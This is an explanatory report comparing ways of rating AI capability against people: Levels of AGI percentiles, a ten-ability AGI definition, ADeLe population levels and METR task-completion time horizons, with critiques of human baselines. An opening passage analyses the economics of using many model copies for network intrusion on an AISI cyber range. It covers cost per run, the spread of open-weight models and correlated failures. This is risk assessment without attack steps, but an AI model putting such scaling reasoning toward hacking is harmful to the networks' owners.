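None of this affects a model's tier. Two models that solve the same expert-level tasks are both "expert-level" even if one costs a hundred times as much to run. The label makes sense for people because experts are all fairly expensive and nobody can copy them. If an expert charged $100 an hour, 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,000. An attacker who wanted to break into 100 such networks in the same week would have to find dozens of experts willing to commit a crime.

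With a model, the attacker could start 100 runs at once for around $17,000, or about $168 each. If every network were like Zero Energy, about half the runs would finish within 15.4 hours. In the formula for expected deaths from biological attacks, the number of attackers depended on how many people were willing and able to try, but in hacking one person can now make many attempts. "Expert-level" therefore understates what such a system can do, even if each copy is no better than a single human expert.

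OpenAI's High threshold takes this into account because it refers to scale, but a tier based on years of experience can't, however carefully AISI rates the tasks. AISI publishes costs separately, and they vary widely. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price per run doesn't mean a low price per successful attack, because the cheaper models did not get as far. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

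Open-weight models matter because their developers can't limit the number of copies or take them back. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI did not predict whether they would match the large gains closed models had made since April.

Extra copies of a model help an attacker only up to a point, because they share the same weaknesses. o1 succeeded on 34.5% of its single attempts at the 40 public challenges, and with ten attempts at each it solved 45% of them. Ten attempts would have solved almost all of the challenges if each had been equally hard for it, but it kept failing the same ones. A hundred human hackers would have different backgrounds, and one might know a trick the rest had missed, so they are less likely than a hundred copies of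 one model to all get stuck in the same place.

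## Percentiles, population levels and task time as replacement scales

Words like "PhD-level" and "apprentice" don't specify which people a machine matched, or on which tasks. Several research groups have tried to replace them with numerical scales that still compare machines with people but define the people more exactly: adults with a given skill, a well-educated adult, everyone in the world, or professionals timed at their own kind of work.

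### Percentiles of skilled adults

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale has five levels above level 0, which covers tools without AI.

| Level | Performance required | Example with a single task |
|---|---|---|
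| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

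An AI has to reach a level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to earn that level as a general system. In September 2023 the team judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI.

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. This avoids giving a system credit for beating people who never learned the task, but someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues did not always follow their own rule. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Most people can't draw well, and DALL-E 2 might not have reached the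 50th percentile among working illustrators.

An Expert AGI would be in the top tenth of skilled adults on most tasks, and hardly any person is. If ten abilities were unrelated, one person in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) would be in the top tenth on all ten, so probably nobody alive would qualify. But human abilities are somewhat correlated. If scores follow a normal curve and any two abilities correlate at 0.5, about one person in 600 would qualify. With 100 such tasks, about one in 800 would be in the top tenth on at least 90.

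Even these figures are too generous, because they are based on the assumption that everyone has learned every task. The comparison group for reading X-rays is radiologists, and the group for writing Finnish is people fluent in Finnish. Few people belong to both groups, and nobody belongs to hundreds of such groups, so an Expert AGI would be more like a large staff of good specialists than any one expert.

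Morris and colleagues proposed no test for their levels. They left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected that share to be very high but below 100%. Until somebody chooses the tasks, people who agree about everything a model can do can still assign it different levels.

A newer proposal from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), keeps the percentiles but uses a fixed comparison group. It proposes testing systems on ten faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition, and giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles for each system. Only hypothetical profiles have been published so far, because several faculties lack good tests.

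They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties could match at least half of the people in the sample. This is true for each faculty separately. But if every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten, and the same share is below it on all ten. A system exactly at the median throughout would therefore beat one person in eleven at everything, and nearly everyone else would beat it at something. Very few people have a profile that even, so a "median human" in this sense is unusual.

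### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these skills into ten abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analyzing which test scores correlate in people. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

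| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The individual rows are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as remembering tomorrow what a user told it today. In the vision category, it scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes mental rotation, a task that newer models also failed in LEVANTE-bench.

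Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but the theory of human intelligence doesn't determine which weights are right for a machine, and other weights would change the total considerably. GPT-5 would score 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up 60% of the score and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally. It would score 46% if those three made up only 10%.

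Adding up the scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A system could reach 90% without being able to store any memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in people, an extreme deficiency in one area usually causes serious problems in daily life, and it recalculates the scores with averages that penalize uneven profiles. One such family of averages is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

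Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities, each from 0 to 1. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With p = 0.5, GPT-5 scores 49% and GPT-4 scores 15%. As p approaches 0, both scores approach 0%, because each model has a zero on at least one ability. That would be a fair warning to someone who needs all ten abilities, but it would hide almost all the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

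It is also unclear how a well-educated adult would score. The sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a problem in integral calculus. Many people with degrees would miss at least one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues list this definition among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. If graduates averaged 80%, a system could match them on every ability and still fall 20 points short of AGI.

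*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming its comparison group precisely, but also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system need only perform well when prompted. A well-educated adult often notices, without being asked, that a task needs doing.

### Levels based on everyone in the world

Romero and colleagues start from ADeLe, a framework that rates how much a question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A language model assigns the ratings, from 0 to 5 or higher, using written descriptions of each level. This makes ADeLe criterion-referenced. Its designers also assumed, as a rule of thumb, that each extra level makes success ten times rarer among people. Romero and colleagues tested this assumption, using the formula

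L = −log_B(p)

where L is the level of a question and p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. The base B is the number of times rarer success becomes with each level.

| Base | Level of a question that 2% would get right | Share who would get a level-3 question right |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1, fitted for knowledge | 2.4 | 1 in 133 |
| 10, the original assumption | 1.7 | 1 in 1,000 |
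| 32, fitted for volume | 1.1 | 1 in 33,000 |

Volume reflects how long a competent person needs to read and complete a task. A level 3 in volume is therefore a far rarer achievement than a level 3 in knowledge, so comparing the two without recalibration would mislead.

To find the base for an ability, the researchers took the questions that mainly required that ability. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each ADeLe level and fitted a straight line to the averages. If difficulty, counted in powers of ten, rises by m per level, the base B is 10ᵐ. The slope for attention was 1.24, which gives a base of about 17.

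They describe the base for comprehension as roughly 1, but their detailed results give 1.60. If the base were exactly 1, everyone would succeed at every level, because every power of 1 is 1, and the formula couldn't assign a level to a question that some people fail. With a base of 1.60, a question that 2% of people would get right has a level of 8.3, well above 5, where ADeLe's top category starts.

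The fit is also poor for some abilities. For spatial reasoning, the line starts at 1.95 and rises by only 0.10 per level, so most of the difficulty is in the starting point, which the formula leaves out. For social cognition, the slope is negative, so questions rated harder on ADeLe seemed easier for people. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions at the higher levels.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate the results. On one question, 19% of the 15-year-olds who took an international school test could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The prompt asked what share of all people would succeed, considering age, schooling, health and how much people forget.

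To check the method, they gave models one group's results, such as those from one country, and asked the models to predict the results of everyone who took the test. They then compared these predictions with the group's unadjusted results.

| Test | Correlation with full results, unadjusted | Correlation with full results, models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR, a set of reasoning tests | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
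| TIMSS, school mathematics and science | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

On ICAR, the best model reduced the average error from about 7 percentage points to 3. On TIMSS, every model's predictions followed the true order of difficulty less closely than the unadjusted figures did. The method is meant to represent the whole world instead of convenient samples, but it worked best for countries that already supply many of those samples. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

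Even the good result on ICAR is limited evidence about the world's population, because most people in its main sample were students and about three-quarters lived in the United States. Predicting that sample's scores is much easier than predicting how a farmer in Indonesia would score, and no data exist to check the second prediction.

The researchers acknowledge that an AI could also reach "human level" more easily because they compare it with the whole world's population, including babies and people with dementia, rather than with healthy, educated adults.

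### How long a task takes a person

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by the clock. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

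P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the horizon, the task time at which P is one half. The parameter β measures how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

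A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model completes every task shorter than that. Suppose β is 0.7, an invented but plausible value:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 4 hours | 79% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 100 hours | 29% |

This model would fail about one in eleven of the one-hour tasks, so a manager who gave it a week's worth of short jobs without checking them would miss some failures.

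Retrying a failed task may not help either. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. So the time a task takes a person leaves out a lot of what makes it hard for a model.

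Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how closely a task's difficulty for AI is related to the time it takes people, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with human time. Outside that range, it rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. A steady doubling time shows that horizons are growing exponentially, but not that ability is.

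METR times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years' experience on average. But they are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

METR's times also leave out people who tried a task and failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

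Time-horizon estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks then, and it had to guess how long many of them would take a human. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. The November update added longer tasks, partly to reduce this uncertainty.

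A time horizon also depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of machine-learning problems and estimated about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's estimate, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, more than six times METR's. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that updating its own tasks had slightly changed what it was estimating.

The tasks are also easier to mark than most work, because METR prefers ones that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests that require judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

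Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasters had derived the extrapolated figures from a separate capability index, so some of the gap may come from that derivation rather than METR's measurements. But the gap is in the direction METR would expect, because METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

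### How researchers collect human baselines

All of these scales need good data on people, and such data are scarce. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei, Paskov and colleagues. It found that researchers often used small or convenience samples, gave people and models different sets of questions, or didn't report how uncertain the human score was. The review includes a checklist for improving human baselines.

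*HumanVQA* (2026) found similar gaps in 101 reports on benchmarks for vision-language models. Only 49 had a human baseline, and just one of those mentioned a time limit, which can change human scores a lot. One test Romero and colleagues used, from the UK Biobank health study, gives people two minutes for 13 reasoning questions. With an hour, most people would surely do better, and a model whose answers hadn't changed would drop to a lower percentile.

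Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should report the number of human participants and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers with no human baseline should explain why and justify whatever comparison they use instead. Readers could then at least see how many experts a claim of "above expert level" was based on.

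### The scales and the three questions

The designers of these scales have mostly worked on defining the comparison group, with very different amounts of human data.

| Scale | Comparison group | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults who have the skill | None collected for the levels |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' definition | A well-educated adult | Tasks adapted from psychologists' tests |
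| ADeLe, as recalibrated | Everyone in the world | Test results, extrapolated by language models |
| Time horizon | Technical professionals new to the project | Timed attempts, with estimates for some tasks |

METR uses the narrowest comparison group but has the most direct evidence about it, while Romero and colleagues use the broadest group and have to estimate most of what they need to know about it.

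Time horizons and ADeLe depend more than the other scales on people and machines finding the same tasks hard, because both use difficulty for people to predict what a model can do. METR's data support this assumption for software tasks, apart from the flat stretch that Fithian found. The recalibration of ADeLe corrects only the estimates of how hard questions are for people. Even if it shows that one person in a thousand could answer a question, a model could still get that question right and miss one that half the world could answer.

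Levels of AGI compares a system with people separately on each task. It doesn't depend on a shared order of difficulty, so it offers little help with tasks nobody has tested. Morris and colleagues argue that if a system passes a broad enough test, including new tasks that testers keep adding, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. That would have been wrong for models that did very well on expert exams but poorly on BabyVision's pictures of stacked blocks, unless testers had thought to include such pictures.

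Hendrycks and colleagues rely most on the assumption that abilities go together in machines as they do in people, since their ten categories come from human test scores. Hou and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this assumption, because psychologists' categories did not reliably beat random groupings. GPT-5's zero for storing memories still correctly describes the tasks it failed. It is less certain that a model with full marks on the sample reasoning tasks would solve other problems that psychologists would call reasoning.

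A time horizon doesn't divide abilities into categories, so it can't show which ones a model lacks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A model could have a horizon of a day for debugging software and a few minutes for another kind of office work.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues think it is essential to test a system on a job's actual work when making a decision about that job, whatever the system's cognitive profile. Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.
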